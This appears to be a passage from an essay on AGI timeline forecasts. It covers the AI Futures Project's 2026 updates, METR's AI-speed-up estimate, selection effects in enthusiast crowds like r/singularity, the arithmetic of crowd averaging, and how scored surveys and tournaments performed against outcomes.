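Lab leaders know things that outsiders don't. According to the AGI Society, the proposed Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so people who judged the company by its public products underestimated what it could do. But what the leaders say also helps them raise money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI attracts investment because the promise is vague and distant, which makes it almost impossible to check. This fits Altman's undefined AGI better than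 Musk's one-year deadlines, which anyone can check. Musk kept setting them after the first had failed, though, so being wrong can't have hurt him much.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It also says that the labs are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, which it considers the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Both points are right, but they conflict because the labs are not independent. It is sensible to take lab leaders seriously on what their systems can already do or soon will, allowing for some delay, and to give much less weight to their dates for an undefined "AGI".

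### A specialist forecast for 2027

Outsiders with access to a lab's internal evidence could avoid part of this conflict. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast draws on such evidence. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The forecast's long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the most likely year.

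The group's dates have since moved later, then earlier. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had become only slightly shorter by August.

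The November update changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

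Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Under their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

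They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI sped up their work pointed to mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

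The agreement between these methods is weaker than it looks, because several of them rely on evidence from one company. The filtered model is especially fragile, since it discards more than 96% of its futures to match a single uncertain estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Their record is also a reason to take them seriously. Todd notes that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he examined.

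Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but objects to the second step. Tadepalli argues that evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that an automated researcher would soon master everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that has to be collected in the real world. People with long timelines usually doubt this step, and METR didn't examine it. The objection applies much more to the 35–65% forecast than to the one about AI researchers.

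Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks people are right to move their dates earlier but should have done so sooner, instead of waiting for METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their internal pace. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

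## Selection effects and the accuracy of informal crowds

The AI Futures Project's forecasters study AI for a living, while most people who reply to a Reddit thread presumably don't. The typical date in a thread also depends partly on who replies. A selection effect, the distortion that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't, could push an r/singularity thread towards early dates in three ways.

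Selection can skew the subreddit's predictions toward earlier dates through who joins and who comments. People who expect AGI in a few years have more reason to subscribe than people who expect it in 2090. Among members, someone with a firm prediction of 2027 has something to post, while someone who is unsure but guesses mid-century may scroll past.

The third selection effect comes from who stays after a predicted date passes without AGI. If people who predicted AGI by 2025 lose interest and leave, the next thread loses the members most likely to have learned caution and keeps those who still believe AGI is close. The effect could also go the other way, because the keenest members may be the ones who leave, and people who stay may choose later dates after a miss.

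Nobody has measured selection effects on r/singularity, so studies of other groups that differ in their enthusiasm for AI have to serve as stand-ins. These studies can indicate how large a gap selection might produce, but they can't supply a date for the subreddit.

### How far enthusiasts differ from other groups

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups separately. The group most like an enthusiasts' forum was the 72 respondents who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012. Most did technical work, and they were committed to building general AI instead of narrow tools. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were critical of big claims. It was 2050 for the other two groups, members of a Greek professional association and the hundred most-cited AI authors.

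The enthusiasts expected human-level AI about ten years sooner than the technical researchers did. The groups' median dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were all between 2020 and 2024. They disagreed more about what would follow, with the AGI group giving a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI and the most-cited authors giving 50%.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI conference-goers replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. The median date for all respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or later. A plain average of the four medians would be 2047. Enthusiasm may not explain all of the difference in response rates, because Müller and Bostrom had organised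 or hosted the conferences and the attendees knew who was asking.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To see whether other non-respondents shared his doubts, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply and got three answers. Two highly cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the third person gave a later date than the philosophy group's median. Three replies are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to assume that all non-respondents were sceptics.

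Two older polls that Müller and Bostrom reprint show a wider gap. At a 2006 Dartmouth College meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 respondents said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or would never exist. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 attendees gave machines a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The Dartmouth question set a higher bar, so the choice of crowd doesn't explain the whole gap.

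The EA Forum poll resembles a Reddit thread more closely, because anyone on the forum could vote and readers could see how individuals had voted. *Quick polls on AI timelines* gives medians of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts and 2038.5 for the singularity. The comparable figures from a 2023 survey of LessWrong were 2030 and 2040. The poll's organiser suspected that members who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines, which would make the forum's true median later than 2035. One commenter said he had no idea how to choose a median year, and a poll of dates can easily miss people like him.

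Even so, 2035 is later than the dates Metaculus has shown for general AI since 2023. A community that is interested in AGI, or worried about it, doesn't always predict earlier dates than other forecasters do.

The largest measured gap is between the staff of an AI company and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the responding staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

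*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that in August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees internally. Adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers, and counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

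Selection alone does not explain the gap between 39% and 91%. People who expect a lot from AI are surely more eager to work at Anthropic, and employees have a financial interest in its success. But staff also use the tools all day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. Both groups linked the automation of their own job to higher unemployment in much the same way, which suggests that they reason alike from different experience. An r/singularity member who tries every new model could predict early dates for the same reason, and could be right to do so.

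### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared lean

The usual defence of informal crowds is that individual errors cancel out. They do when some people are too early and others too late. Suppose the guesses are g₁, g₂ and so on, their average is m and the true year is T. Then:

(m − T)² = average of (gᵢ − T)² − average of (gᵢ − m)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how much they disagree. The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the differences from the average guess sum to zero.

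Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, and compare two invented crowds.

| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error | Crowd's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 2029, 2031 | 38.67 | 2.67 | 36 | 6 years |
| 2027, 2035, 2049 | 86.67 | 82.67 | 4 | 2 years |

The members of the top crowd are better forecasters on average, yet the error in their combined date is three times as large. Their guesses are all too early and differ little, so their errors don't cancel out. Adding a thousand more people with the same views would still leave the combined date six years too early. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't help either, because their median is 2029.

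Disagreement doesn't always make the average more accurate, though. If somebody who writes "2100" joins the top crowd, the average moves to late 2046 and its error grows to almost twelve years. The variance goes up, but the average individual error goes up by more. People who are wrong in the other direction by a reasonable amount would improve the average, but selection is likely to remove them.

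### Seeing other people's answers

The same arithmetic illustrates the effect of replying in public. If each member of the bottom crowd reads the others' guesses and moves halfway towards the crowd's average of 2037, the guesses become 2032, 2036 and 2043. Individuals are now much more accurate, with an average squared error of 24.67, but that improvement comes entirely from lower variance, and the crowd's average still misses by two years. A reader of the thread would see guesses spread over 11 years instead of 22 and might take this for growing certainty.

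If they move halfway towards the top comment, which says 2027, the guesses become 2027, 2031 and 2038, and the crowd's average, which was two years late, is now three years early. The crowd's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether people respond to the whole range of answers or to the one with the most votes.

A crowd can still forecast well after its members discuss the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants' median forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so plenty of useful disagreement remained after the discussion. However, the institute didn't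 run a version without discussion for comparison, and its participants had an incentive to be accurate that Reddit commenters lack.

People can make the same mistake without reading each other's predictions if they start from the same information. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. They also supplied a revenue figure for the AI companies, part of which was months out of date. The median forecast was too low on both questions. The outdated figures can explain only part of the misses, but a larger sample wouldn't have reduced any error they introduced, because all respondents were given the same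 figures.

News can have a similar effect. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test on which the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 had been below 24%, so o3 passed it a year early. People who answered after the announcement forecast much higher scores, and their median was slightly above the actual result. A prediction thread that opened the week after such an announcement would probably show the same jump.

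### How enthusiasts' forecasts turned out

Everyone has a poor record on long-range AI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala, whose database of old AI predictions supplied the counting rules for a thread, could not distinguish experts' timelines from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom cite this line of work for the observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away whatever year they answer, which means the predicted dates contain little information about AI.

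Short-range forecasts are easier to score, and the AI Digest survey is the closest equivalent to a scored r/singularity thread. The organisers recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, so respondents selected themselves. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the researchers' date of 2047. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

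| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
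| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record for a self-selected crowd, and the misses don't suggest that hype inflated its forecasts overall. Progress matched or exceeded the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, and revenue was nearly double the forecast. The crowd clearly overestimated progress on one benchmark and how much the public would worry.

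Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is close to the 80% expected. For revenue, only 58% did, so respondents were overconfident in addition to guessing too low.

Epoch AI also checked whether people who expected HLMI sooner were better forecasters. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates (higher is better). If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

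However, the comparison includes few real sceptics. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, the average AI researcher would consider most of the "later" group optimists. Nearly three-quarters of respondents also reported professional or academic experience in AI, probably a far higher share than on r/singularity.

A correct benchmark forecast also does not show that the forecaster's HLMI date is right. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress towards HLMI they think benchmark gains indicate, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about AGI.

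### When the experts are too late

The 2022 tournament is a longer test, with 38 of its 172 questions settled by mid-2025. Both groups of participants were too cautious about AI, and the superforecasters were more so. The percentages, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute, are the probabilities participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
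|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So their underestimates of AI progress didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

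Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the group medians failed to beat the trend rule. Anyone who claims forecasting skill for an r/singularity thread should have to show that it beats the trend rule.

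AI researchers' forecasts seem to have been too late by much wider margins in mathematics. In the 2016 wave of the survey that Grace led, their typical date for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, was about 2050. Their typical date for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was about 2059. In July 2025, about 25 years before the Putnam date, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The Olympiad is for school pupils and covers less mathematics than the Putnam, so a gold medal there is not equivalent to a Putnam win. But both contests require original proofs within a time limit, so AI seems unlikely to take until 2050 to match the best Putnam entrants.

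The 2059 milestone is harder to judge because it also requires AI to work autonomously and come up with the theorems itself. People set the Olympiad's problems and posed the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI released a proposed AI-written solution in September 2026. Still, an AI model was working on a famous open problem more than thirty years before the researchers expected AI to routinely produce publishable work.

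Errors like these are a good reason to move one's own dates earlier than the researchers', at least for work whose results a computer or an expert can check. They are much weaker evidence about HLMI, which also includes plumbing and surgery. They also don't show that the people who gave earlier dates knew something the researchers didn't. A forecaster in 2016 who knew no mathematics and halved every waiting time the experts gave would have predicted 2033 for the Putnam, a much better date than theirs. But if she had expected hydrogen to get cheaper twice as fast as the tournament's experts did, her forecast would have been even worse than theirs.

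To show skill, forecasters would have to answer many questions, including some where progress turned out fast and some where it turned out slow, and tell in advance which were which. A single AGI date per person isn't enough to test this. Early dates can also be wrong within AI, as Metaculus's missed median for weakly general AI and Musk's failed deadline show.

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. If he does, Reddit users who predicted 2029 will have beaten the superforecasters, whether they used a careful model or picked the year because it sounded exciting.
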